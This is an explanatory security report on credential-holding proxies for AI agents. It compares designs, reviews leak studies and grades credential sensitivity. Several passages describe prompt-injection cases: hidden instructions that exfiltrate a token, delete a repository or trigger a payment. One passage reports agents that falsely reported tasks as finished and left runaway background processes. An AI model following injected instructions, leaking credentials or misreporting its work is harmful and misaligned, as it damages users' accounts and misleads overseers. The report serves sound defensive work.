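# When an AI agent's access to a service should go through a credential-holding proxy

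## What a credential-holding proxy is

A credential-holding proxy is a separate program that holds the credential an AI agent needs to work on an outside service, such as GitHub. The credential proves to the service that the agent may act there. The proxy keeps it out of the agent's reach and uses it on the agent's requests. Whoever sets up the agent could instead put the credential where the agent can read it, for instance in a configuration file or an environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts).

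An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a program carries the action out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it finishes the task. The agent acts through tools, which may be as general as a command line or as narrow as a function that looks up one customer record. A capability is one kind of action that an agent can take on one service through a tool. For example, opening a pull request on GitHub (a proposal to change the code in a repository) and deleting a repository are separate capabilities, even if the agent uses the same tool and credential for both.

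The credential is a piece of data, such as an API key, a password, a token, a session cookie or a private key. Many credentials are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy because the service checks only the credential and not who sent it.

Operators usually run the agent's code and commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment such as a container, a virtual machine or a confined process. A sandbox protects what is outside it, but the agent may have few restrictions inside. In sandboxes made by the software company Docker, for example, the agent has full control of its virtual machine, including administrator rights. The agent can read any key stored inside the sandbox.

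That matters because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a repository whose README contains unusual instructions, which the coding agent then incorporates into its actions. ZenML's tutorial *Credential proxy* describes a worse case, in which an agent looks up facts in a private wiki that requires a token. The easy way to provide the token is to put it in the agent's environment. The agent then reads a wiki page containing a hidden instruction to run a command that sends the token to a stranger's web server. The agent runs commands of this kind all day, so this one causes no error or alert. With a proxy, the sandbox contains no copy of the token for such a command to send, although the agent can still misuse the access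 it has.

### One request, step by step

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how the mechanism handles a request. Suppose an agent in a Docker sandbox has to open a pull request with GitHub's command-line program.

Before the agent starts, the user stores a GitHub token on the host, the computer that runs the sandbox. On a Mac the token goes into the system keychain, on Windows into the Credential Manager, and on a Linux server without a keyring into a file protected only by its access permissions. The user can instead store a command that fetches the token. The host runs this command when the proxy needs the token and keeps the result for 55 minutes by default.

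The sandbox contains only a placeholder for the key, a string such as `proxy-managed`, which is useless to a thief. Some programs need the placeholder because they won't start unless the variable where they expect a key contains something. When the agent gives its command, the GitHub program builds an HTTP request and may copy the placeholder into the authorisation header, the line that carries the caller's credential.

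The request then leaves the virtual machine through a proxy on the host, because Docker routes all outbound TCP traffic there. The proxy decrypts the request, checks whether the destination matches a service declared in the sandbox's configuration, and determines which header to write and what value to put in it. GitHub's API matches, so the proxy overwrites the header with the real token, encrypts the request again and forwards it. GitHub checks the token, opens the pull request and replies through the proxy. The agent still has the same worthless stand-in.

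The proxy adds the token only to requests for the service's domains, and only over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP. It forwards plain HTTP requests without the real credential. If a configuration comes from someone other than Docker, the user must also approve the domains that may receive the credential. A service may expose the credential in its reply by repeating the request's headers in an error message. For secrets that a user has manually tied to a domain, the proxy therefore searches the reply for the value, including its percent-encoded and base64 forms, and masks what it finds. Docker concedes that this cannot guarantee secrecy, because a service could, for example, return the secret split across two fields.

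For those hand-configured secrets, the proxy looks in chosen headers for a randomly generated placeholder and replaces it with the real value, rather than overwriting a header whatever it contains. A program in the sandbox therefore has to send the placeholder, which only the proxy can exchange for the real secret.

Searching the agent's environment for the credential is one way to check that the proxy has kept it out. In ZenML's demonstration, a search of the agent container's environment for the wiki token finds nothing, while the same search in the proxy's container finds the token. A user of Docker's sandboxes reported on DZone that a similar search came back empty although the agent had made authenticated requests throughout the session. This check can miss keys stored in files. Docker's sandboxes by default share the user's project folder with the agent, and Anthropic warns that such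 folders often hold keys in `.env` files or package manager settings. If the project folder contains a copy of the key, the agent can read it despite the proxy.

### Two ways to build it

A proxy that inserts a credential has to read and change the request, but HTTPS is designed to stop anyone between the client and the service from doing either. An ordinary web proxy only relays the encrypted traffic, so it cannot add a header to the request inside. Anthropic's guide describes two ways around this.

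One is TLS termination, named after the encryption protocol that HTTPS uses. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which changes the request while it is readable and sends it over a second encrypted connection to the real service. To do this, the proxy has to impersonate the service. A program that connects to GitHub checks for a certificate in GitHub's name, signed by a certificate authority it trusts. The proxy issues its own certificate in GitHub's name and signs it with its own authority, which the operator adds to the trusted list inside the sandbox. Docker calls this a man-in-the-middle, a term that usually refers to an attack, though here the sandbox's owner sets it up on purpose. The certificates require some maintenance.

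The agent's traffic also has to reach the proxy. Most command-line programs use the proxy named in two standard environment variables, `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, but some do not. For example, the built-in `fetch()` function of Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript, ignores the variables unless the operator turns on support, which is possible from version 24. An operator can redirect such traffic at the network level. Anthropic's guide also describes a stricter arrangement in which the container has no network, only a socket (a local channel between programs) that leads to the proxy on the host, so a program that ignores the variables gets no connection.

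Calls to the language model itself can use a simpler variant. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the operator change the address it sends these calls to. If the operator sets it to a local proxy's address, Claude Code sends plain HTTP, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the real service. Nobody has to install a certificate, but the setting covers only model calls.

The other way to build the proxy is as a custom tool. The agent calls a tool with a few defined operations instead of composing the authenticated request itself. A service outside the sandbox carries out the operation and contacts the remote system over its own connection, so it doesn't have to intercept encrypted traffic. In Anthropic's example, the agent passes git commands to a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common standard for connecting language models to tools). That server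 forwards them to a git proxy on the host, which adds the authentication and connects to the remote repository.

This works only if the service runs outside the agent's sandbox. If an MCP server runs inside the sandbox with the key in its settings file, the agent can reach the key, even though it calls the server the same way in both cases. Docker runs its MCP gateway on the host and keeps the gateway's secrets there.

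A TLS-terminating proxy works with programs that already use HTTP, without requiring changes to them. A custom tool, by contrast, has to be written for each service, but its developer can limit it to chosen operations. A plain injecting proxy has no such limit unless the operator adds one. ZenML notes that its demonstration proxy attaches the token to any call to the permitted host, whatever the path or method.

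### What falls outside the definition

In both constructions, a credential-holding proxy is a program outside the agent's sandbox that keeps the real credential and uses it on the agent's requests, so the agent never receives it. Vendors describe other arrangements in very similar words, and three of them are easy to confuse with such a proxy.

A secret store, such as 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager, keeps credentials safe until an authorised program requests one. If the agent makes the request, the key enters the sandbox the first time the agent needs it, and the store can no longer control what happens to it. The store can instead supply the key to a proxy. Docker's proxy, for example, can use either of these stores; a program on the host fetches the key, and the sandbox still holds the stand-in. A buyer told that a product "integrates with a vault" therefore still needs to know which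 program receives the key.

A launcher reads the key from storage and puts it in an environment variable when the agent starts. This is better than keeping keys in source code, and ZenML's wiki example uses this shortcut. But commands the agent runs can read the variable, including a command it picked up from a hostile web page.

The third is an ordinary filtering proxy, which allows traffic to some destinations and blocks the rest. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, a light sandbox for single commands and agents, has one built in. By default, this proxy checks the host name the client supplies against a list and does not decrypt traffic, so it cannot insert a credential. An agent that needs a key for a permitted site must therefore still have the key inside the sandbox. Many products filter traffic and hold credentials in one program, which is convenient but makes it less obvious that either function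 can exist without the other.

The definition concerns the credential that the outside service accepts, so the agent may well hold some other secret. In ZenML's demonstration, the agent has a token for the proxy that is valid for one run. An injected command could read that token and use it to call the proxy, but the wiki would not accept it.

It also applies to each credential separately, so a product can meet it for one credential but not another. Docker normally keeps OAuth tokens (which a service issues after a user signs in) on the host, but if a configuration sets the `passthrough` option, the real token goes into the sandbox.

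### A test case: NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell is the chip maker NVIDIA's runtime for agents, and NVIDIA's descriptions of it differ on the point that decides whether it is a credential-holding proxy. *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026), a short NVIDIA question-and-answer page last updated in March, describes two mechanisms. For calls to a language model, a router removes any credential the sandbox supplies and inserts the real key. For other services, the agent "receives the credentials as environment variables". *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (2026), a second NVIDIA page, updated in June, keeps the same division. If that description is accurate, OpenShell is a credential-holding proxy for model keys and a launcher for everything else.

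NVIDIA's *Providers*, however, says that the environment variables contain opaque placeholders, which the proxy replaces with the real credentials just before it forwards a request. An earlier version of that technical documentation also describes placeholders. The two question-and-answer pages don't mention them, either because they reflect a still older design or because they leave out this detail. The difference matters because a prompt injection could make the agent leak a real GitHub token stored in an environment variable, whereas leaking a placeholder would not expose the token.

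The proxy replaces a placeholder with the real credential only if two checks pass. The network policy must allow the program and the destination, and the credential's own list must include the host, port and path. If an agent sends its GitHub placeholder to another site, the proxy refuses the request, even if the network policy permits that site. The proxy can make the replacement in headers, in a URL's query string and in its path, where some services put their tokens. Amazon's cloud services expect a cryptographic signature on each request, so the proxy computes the signature instead and doesn't send the secret key.

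Model keys used to be handled separately, but NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* now puts them under the same placeholder mechanism as other credentials. It also describes a setting that lets an operator stop the proxy from decrypting traffic to a given destination, which also stops the proxy from replacing placeholders in that traffic.

The last part of the definition is that the program must be outside the sandbox. In the older architecture, which NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes, the supervisor handled credentials. It ran inside the same container or virtual machine as the agent and started the agent as a restricted child process. If the sandbox is only the confined process, the supervisor was outside it, but an agent that broke out of that process would have been in the same container or virtual machine as the credentials.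 NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page now says that the supervisor keeps real credentials outside the agent's workload altogether, so OpenShell as now documented meets the definition for the credentials it delivers as placeholders.

### Older roots

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that security engineers still cite. Two of them are least privilege, which means that a program should have only the rights its job requires, and complete mediation, which means that the system should check every access to every object. A proxy that keeps the key and examines each request applies both principles to an agent. The closest precedent in use is ssh-agent, a helper program for SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote machines. It holds a user's private keys and signs login challenges for other programs, which never obtain the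 keys. Docker's sandboxes still use it for git over SSH, so a process inside a sandbox can request a signature but cannot read or copy the key. Signing on the agent's behalf does not work with a bearer credential, because the service must receive the secret itself, so a proxy has to put the secret into the message if the agent is not to do it.

### The three criteria

Not every agent needs a credential-holding proxy. Anthropic recommends one for systems that serve many customers or process untrusted content, and notes that a developer running a coding agent on a laptop has different requirements. The choice is best made separately for each capability, using three criteria. Credential sensitivity is how much harm someone could do with a copy of the credential, which depends on what it authorises and how soon it expires. Tool power is how much the agent can do on the service with its legitimate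 access. Network reach is where code in the sandbox can send data, which determines whether a stolen credential can be sent out of the sandbox.

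## What the proxy prevents and what it leaves

An attacker who has steered an agent can harm its user's account on an outside service in two ways. In credential theft, the attacker copies the credential and uses it from their own machine. In credential misuse, the attacker gets the agent to do the harm with its existing access, without copying the credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, lists the two as separate threats and summarizes misuse as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." A credential-holding proxy defends against theft but does much less about misuse, so its value depends on which threat the operator has more reason to fear.

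The argument for the proxy has three premises. An agent may do things its user does not want, because someone has steered it or because it makes a mistake. Code in the agent's sandbox can send out or log anything it can read. A bearer credential works for whoever obtains it. If all three hold, the credential should be kept where the agent cannot read it.

### Agents do things their users do not want

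The largest body of evidence on steering comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The competition had 41 scenarios, each with one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as an email, a code comment or a web page, that the agent would come across during an ordinary job. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the planted text is an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer did not reveal the attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or roughly 3% of the time. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's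 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are low, and the conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen. The models also date from 2025, and their successors may do better. But a low success rate gives little protection when attackers can easily try many times. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to succeed.

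Better training also may not bring the rate to zero. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text and has no such separation to enforce, so he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. The problem also occurs outside competitions. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, list recent incidents that include prompt injections that gave access to private GitHub repositories.

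Agents also make mistakes when nobody has hidden an instruction. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) summarises an earlier two-week test of live agents by Shapira and colleagues. Some agents turned brief requests into background processes that never ended, and some reported a task as finished when the state of the machine showed otherwise. An agent that makes such mistakes could also print a key into a log or delete the wrong thing without an attacker's involvement.

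### What the agent's code can read, it can leak

A large study of agent skills provides evidence for the second premise. A skill is a package of plain-language instructions, usually with scripts for the agent to run, that teaches an agent a task. People share skills on public marketplaces. In many frameworks, the scripts run directly on the user's machine, where they can read environment variables and configuration files without permission.

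In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace as of 12 February 2026. They searched the sample for key names, key formats and risky code, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a container with Claude Code and planted fake credentials, each marked to identify the skill being tested, in environment variables and configuration files, where users commonly keep real ones. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary request and three times with a hostile instruction in the material it processed, such as a web page telling the agent to output the API key. In all, 1,427 skills behaved suspiciously, and three reviewers compared each one's behavior with its documentation.

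The reviewers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious. One advertised weather forecasts while it sent the user's credential file to an attacker's address. The other 437 leaked through carelessness, and the reviewers counted 1,371 faults in them. Most of the faults (1,007, or 73.5%) exposed a credential through the script's output, typically because a developer had added a print statement to check a value and never removed it. In an ordinary program, that line shows the key to whoever is at the screen. An agent framework, however, captures what a script prints and adds it to the text the model reads, so anyone who can get the agent to repeat earlier output can obtain the key. A skill for Google Workspace printed its access token and refresh token this way.

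Chen and colleagues write that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with their run counts. Only 283 skills leaked in at least two of their three ordinary runs, and they put the other 237 in a group that behaved normally until attacked. Still, 200 of the 283 were carelessly written rather than malicious, so credentials do leak even without an attacker. The 3.1% figure comes from a single marketplace and may not hold for others.

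A proxy would make many of these leaks harmless, because a script that prints an environment variable would print the placeholder. It would not protect keys that developers wrote into a skill's own code, which made up 249 of the faults, in 107 skills. Nor would it protect a token that a script gets by logging in, unless the proxy also handled the login.

Those tests used planted keys, so they don't show how often real keys are within an agent's reach. Maiti's audit looked for real keys among the nine agents at his own company, a healthcare technology business. Each agent had its own virtual machine and needed keys for services such as GitHub, Slack and a model provider. On 11 March 2026, an auditing agent with access to all nine machines searched their shell files, settings and workspaces. On one machine it found 12 keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service,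 in `.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs when a user opens a terminal. Programs started from that terminal inherit the keys. On that machine and one other, any user could read the configuration file that held all of the agent's stored credentials. A third machine had an Amazon key in its `.bashrc`. The other six had no findings above low severity.

The company fixed these problems the same day by taking the keys out of the shell files and restricting the configuration files to their owner. That restriction keeps out other users of the machine, but not an agent that runs as the owner. Some less serious problems, mainly `.env` files scattered through workspaces, remained unfixed.

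The audit found exposed keys but no evidence that anyone had stolen them. Maiti claims that a credential proxy running beside each agent "eliminates the entire class" of such exposures. This follows from the design, since an agent's container cannot expose keys it never had, but he did not measure it. The fleet was still moving to the architecture that included the proxy.

The best objection to the second premise is that an agent that can read a key may still be unable to send it outside the sandbox. Limiting where the sandbox can connect makes theft harder, which is why network reach is a separate criterion. But the limit is seldom complete, because the agent usually has to write something outside the sandbox. For example, an agent allowed to comment on a public GitHub issue can put a key in the comment.

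### A copy keeps working

How much damage a leaked credential can do depends on the third premise. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) observe in *CapSeal* that an agent holding a bearer credential can use it and reveal it. Code that can send the secret to the intended address can usually send it to other addresses too.

The copy then works until it expires or the service revokes it, and owners are often slow to act. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Meli and colleagues, who found many secrets in public GitHub repositories that were still valid long after developers had published them. Deleting a published secret also does not remove copies made elsewhere. After Chen and colleagues reported the keys they had found in skills' source code, developers deleted them from the original repositories, but the same keys remained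 in more than 50 independent copies of those repositories.

The case for a proxy is weaker when an operator can get credentials that are of little use to a thief. A token that expires in ten minutes can be misused for at most that long, and a token that requires proof of a private key is useless to a thief who doesn't also have the key.

### A test of one proxy

The three premises support keeping the credential away from the agent, but a product whose maker promises to do so may still leak it. Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 to check one such product, Corvic Security Vault. They all work for its maker, Corvic AI.

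In this system, code that the agent runs receives only the name of a connector, a stored record that contains an outside service's address, the secret and the header it goes in. When the code sends a request to that address, the vault adds the secret outside the sandbox. In each experiment, the researchers gave the sandbox one connector and ran a fixed set of probes. They wrote down the expected yes-or-no result of each probe beforehand.

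The first experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and was mostly a search for the key. The probes checked the names and values of the environment variables, the file where Linux keeps a process's environment, 12 paths where programs commonly store credentials, and the places where container systems mount secrets. They also tried the internal addresses from which machines in Amazon's and Google's clouds can obtain their own credentials. The second experiment used a GitHub connector and mainly tested whether the vault authenticated all the requests it should and no others.

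As a positive control, the researchers made a call to GitHub that should succeed. It did, and GitHub's reply identified the account, although the code had supplied no credential and its own copy of the request had no authorisation header. As negative controls, they sent requests to echo services, which return whatever headers they receive, and to OpenAI's list of models, which requires a key. The echo services returned no credential. OpenAI refused the calls for lack of authentication even while the GitHub connector was in place, so the vault had not attached the GitHub token to a request for another site. The GitHub call was needed because a sandbox with no network access would have passed most of the test without it, and the calls to other sites were needed to detect a vault that attached its token to every request.

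All 16 scored probes gave the expected result. The sandbox had 20 environment variables, none of which looked like a secret. None of the 12 paths existed, and requests to both cloud addresses timed out after six seconds.

One connector failed, and Kenney and colleagues report it separately from the 16. FRED rejected its call with a message that the API key was missing. The connector was configured to send the key in the authorisation header, but FRED expects it as a URL parameter. No key leaked, so the researchers count this as a functional failure with a secure outcome. It shows that storing a key in a vault does not ensure that the vault sends it in the form the service requires.

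The failure also slightly weakens the evidence from the first experiment. No call in that experiment authenticated, so an echo service may have returned no FRED key either because the vault withheld the key from the wrong site or because the connector was not using it properly anywhere. Only the GitHub experiment had both a working connector and no credential in the responses from other sites.

Sixteen probes on one product are a functional check and cannot show how often such proxies leak. Kenney and colleagues did not try to steer a model during the test, nor did they test redirects, token capture during an OAuth refresh, or a permitted site that an attacker had taken over. Their pattern searches could also have missed a credential in an unfamiliar format. Within those limits, the GitHub result is good evidence that a proxy can authenticate an agent's request without putting the key where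 the agent's code can find it.

They then scored eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying a likelihood rating by an impact rating, each from 1 to 5. The researchers based these ordinal ratings on their own judgement, not on the experiments, and the ratings are useful for ranking the threats.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
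| Credential sent to an unrelated site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the runtime | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The threats whose scores fall to 4 all involve someone obtaining the secret, which the experiments address most directly. The over-privileged connector has the highest remaining score, because a token with write access still has write access when a vault holds it. Prompt injection has the second highest, at 12. Even that drop seems too large if it is read as a change in how often attacks succeed, because a vault doesn't make the model harder to steer. A vault can only reduce what an attacker gains, by an amount that depends on what the agent is still allowed to do.

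### Misuse and the confused deputy

The main objection to the proxy is that an attacker who can get the agent to use the credential may not need a copy of it. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, after a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about a company that sold time on shared computers.

The company's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write in that directory and let it overwrite the file, destroying the billing records.

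The customer never had the right to change that file. They gave the compiler its name, and the compiler used its own authority to change it. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence from the staff, with no way to tell the operating system which one it meant to use for a given file. Hiding the licence from customers would not have helped, since none of them had ever seen it.

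The same thing can happen with an agent behind a proxy. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to sort the open issues in a GitHub repository. Someone has hidden a note in one issue claiming that the repository is an obsolete copy and that the last step of sorting is to delete it. The agent follows the note and runs the delete command. The request goes to GitHub's API, a permitted destination, so the proxy inserts the real token. The token's owner has permission to delete the repository, so GitHub deletes it.

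The token never entered the sandbox, so the agent never saw it, and the proxy sent it only to GitHub. The attack still worked because the token authorised deletion and the proxy let the request through. A token with a narrower scope or a proxy that refused deletions would have stopped it. A plain injecting proxy is something of a confused deputy itself, because it adds the token to a request without checking the operation, which may have come from a stranger's text.

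Hardy's remedy was to give a program a single object that both identified a file and permitted writing to it, so that customers could hand over authority only for their own files. That works for a compiler, because its programmer can decide in advance which object to use for the statistics and which for the debugging output. But a language model makes this choice each time it runs, based on text that may include the attacker's. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that an attacker may get direct access to every tool the model can call, and to judge the risk by the worst the attacker could do with that access.

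When one agent passes work to another, it can become harder to see what the user originally authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without saying that the user wanted the inbox read and nothing more. The finance agent's tool has a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that the instruction came from an invoice.

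Popular software for building agents does little to prevent this unless the developer adds a check. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public source code of three such frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer choose which tools a model may call, but by default none checks whether the model may call a tool with the particular values it has supplied, such as the account to be paid. In a test with a simulated payment system, he gave LangChain a fixed model output that requested changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change.

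Mellafe Zuvic fixed the output in advance, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a model would produce it. For that he cites a companion test of 27 models, in which an injected instruction presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 19%. These were attempts in a sandbox, not completed thefts. Mellafe Zuvic also works alone and offers his own tool for checking the values. His reading of the source code is stronger evidence because other people can repeat it. Keeping the payment key in a proxy would make no difference in the payout case, since the attacker needs the payment and has no use for the key.

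An attacker who manipulates an agent behind a proxy can still misuse its access, but usually less than someone who steals the credential. A stolen GitHub token works from any machine, for everything it authorises, even after the user has shut the agent down. With a proxy, the attacker has to steer the agent into each action, and every request passes through the proxy, where the operator can record or block it. This advantage disappears if the token can create further credentials, because the agent can then request a new key from the service and read it in the reply. The advantage is also small when a single action does the damage, such as deleting a repository.

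## Credential sensitivity

A credential's sensitivity is the harm that someone could do with a copy of it, and it can vary widely among credentials of the same type. One GitHub token may allow its holder to read a single repository for an hour, while another may never expire and allow its holder to delete every repository the owner controls. Five properties explain most of the difference: how long the credential works, what it permits, whether a copy works for anyone, how quickly someone can revoke it, and whether it can create further credentials.

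### Five properties

Credential lifetimes vary widely even within one service. GitHub lists nine kinds of credential that programs can use there. One expires when the automated job using it ends, while a classic personal access token, which a user creates in their account settings and gives to a program, needs no expiry date. Fine-grained personal access tokens, which the user can limit more closely, can also last indefinitely unless an organisation's policy blocks this, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* gives the default limit for organisations as 366 days. Some organisations set shorter limits. Under the policy in the US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Automated PAT Expiration*, every personal access token expires after 90 days.

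A credential's scope is the set of actions and data it authorises, and the default scope can be wide. For example, after an organisation installs a GitHub App, which is an integration with its own permissions, a program acting for the app can request an installation token. If the program doesn't list the permissions it wants, GitHub gives the token every permission the app has. The program can ask for fewer permissions and name the repositories the token may reach, but it cannot get more access than the app already has.

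Whether a copied credential works for anyone who has it depends on what the service checks. An SSH key or an AWS secret key differs slightly from a bearer credential, because the program signs a message with the key and never sends the key itself. This protects the key from someone who intercepts the message, but code that reads the key from a file can sign messages as well as the owner can. A signing key kept inside an agent's sandbox is therefore as easy to steal as a password. A sender-constrained token is better protected, since a thief also needs a separate private key to use it.

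A stolen credential can be revoked only after someone notices the theft and finds a person with the power to revoke it. GitHub makes part of this easy by automatically revoking tokens pushed to a public repository or gist, and by letting anyone who finds a leaked personal access token have it revoked through an API that requires no login (*Token expiration and revocation*). The automatic rule doesn't mention comments on issues, so an owner can't count on it if an agent has posted a token there. An organisation's owner also cannot look up members' classic tokens, so an owner who suspects a leak but doesn't know the token's value may have to block all classic tokens. GitHub offers large companies emergency measures that revoke credentials in bulk, but warns that these will probably break automated systems and that repairing the damage could take months.

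A credential that can create other credentials can undo the protection its other properties give. If an organisation's owner revokes a fine-grained token, any SSH keys created with it continue to work. A thief can therefore use the token to create a key and keep access after the token is revoked. The token's effective lifetime is that of the longest-lived credential a thief could obtain this way.

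### Eight credentials compared

The table grades eight common credentials on these properties. The GitHub entries and the lifetimes for the refresh token and the SSH key follow GitHub's documentation. The other entries describe usual arrangements, which differ between providers. The overall grade is a judgement that assumes the credential has an ordinary scope.

| Credential | Lifetime | Scope | Does a copy work for anyone? | Revocation | Can it create further credentials? | Sensitivity |
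|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free read-only data key | Usually unlimited | Public data | Yes | Owner replaces it | No | Low |
| Model API key with a spending cap | Usually unlimited | Model calls up to the cap, sometimes stored files | Yes | Owner deletes it | Usually not | Low to medium |
| GitHub personal access token | Up to a year, or unlimited | Chosen repositories, or everything the user can reach | Yes | Owner deletes it, or anyone who has its value reports it | Yes, if its permissions include SSH keys | High |
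| GitHub App installation token | 1 hour | Chosen repositories and permissions | Yes | App's owner revokes it, or it expires | Only with rights to administer a repository | Medium |
| AWS access key | Unlimited | Whatever its account user may do | Yes, with its secret part | Owner deactivates it | Yes, including temporary sessions | High |
| AWS temporary session | Set when AWS issues it | One role, which a policy can narrow | Yes | Administrator blocks the role's existing sessions, or it expires | Only if its permissions allow | Medium |
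| OAuth refresh token | 6 months for a GitHub App | What the user granted the application | Often only with the application's own secret | User withdraws the grant | Yes, that is its purpose | High |
| SSH private key | Unlimited, but GitHub deletes it after a year unused | Every server or repository that accepts it | Yes, unless a passphrase protects it | Owner removes the public key wherever it is registered | On a server, yes | High |

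A key to an economic database such as FRED gets the lowest grade even though it never expires, because a thief could get the same figures by registering for their own key. The worst a thief could do with it is probably to use up the owner's request allowance. The spending cap on a model key similarly limits the bill, but it doesn't protect any files the key can open, and a thief who spends the whole allowance stops the agent from working.

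An operator can make a credential much less sensitive without a proxy by choosing a narrower, shorter-lived token. For example, an agent can open the same GitHub pull request with a classic personal access token, which may reach everything its owner can and may never expire, or with an app installation token, which can be limited to one repository and one hour. But to get installation tokens, a program must sign its requests with the app's long-lived private key. That key has to stay outside the sandbox, or the agent's code can use it to get new tokens at any time.

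Refresh tokens cause the same problem more often. A GitHub App's user token lasts eight hours by default, and the application then gets a new one with a refresh token that lasts six months. If both are in the sandbox, the eight-hour limit achieves little. The Google Workspace skill that Chen and colleagues found printing its access token also printed its refresh token.

### How long a thief has

A stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it, whichever comes first, so a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it even if nobody notices the theft. Suppose a thief copies a token from an agent's sandbox, and the owner notices and revokes it 72 hours later. A 90-day token with more than three days left would work for the full 72 hours, while a one-hour token would stop working within an hour of the theft.

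A short expiry therefore helps most when owners are slow to notice a theft. If the owner took 120 days to notice, the thief could use the 90-day token for up to 90 days but the one-hour token for at most an hour. If the owner revoked the token within ten minutes, the thief would have at most ten minutes with either.

The calculation assumes that the theft happens once. But if someone has planted an instruction in a file that the agent reads at the start of every job, the agent might send out each new token as it arrives. Over 72 hours, the thief would get 72 one-hour tokens and have access almost the whole time.

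A token's lifetime is also a poor measure of the damage a thief can do with it. An administrator's token can delete a repository or create a new administrator account in seconds, so a one-hour limit leaves the thief enough time. Expiry doesn't restore deleted data or recover a copied customer list. A short lifetime is most useful when harm builds up over time, as when a thief reads each day's new email or runs up a bill. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, recommends short-lived tokens as the main way to give agents access, but concedes that "Even a short-lived token can cause significant damage if misused."

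### Giving the agent a short-lived token instead

The main alternative to a credential-holding proxy is to give the agent a short-lived token. A trusted program keeps the long-lived credential and uses it to obtain the token. The agent then uses the token to call the service directly.

CB4A is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Kenneth Hartman, an instructor at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, submitted it as an individual on 29 March 2026, and it is not a standard. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months. This one was set to expire on 30 September 2026, and no newer version seems to have replaced it. It is still useful because it compares three ways for a trusted program, which Hartman calls a broker, to give an agent access.

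Model A is the credential-holding proxy, and Model B is the short-lived token. In Model C, the broker gives the agent the real long-lived key and schedules the key to be revoked when the task ends or a time limit passes. Hartman compares them as follows.

| | A: proxy | B: short-lived token | C: real key, revoked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent hold a real credential? | Never | Temporarily | Until revocation |
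| Added delay | High, on every call | Low, once per token | None |
| Single point of failure | Yes | No | No |
| Works with any service | Yes | Only if the service supports short-lived tokens | Yes |
| Possible damage | Minimal | Limited by the token's life | Full until revocation |
| Recommended use | Fallback | Primary | Old services with no alternative |

Model C is the weakest because its security depends on revoking the key. If revocation fails, the agent's copy works indefinitely. Even a successful revocation may take time to work, since services often cache the results of permission checks. On GitHub, SSH keys created during the task might also keep working after the token is revoked.

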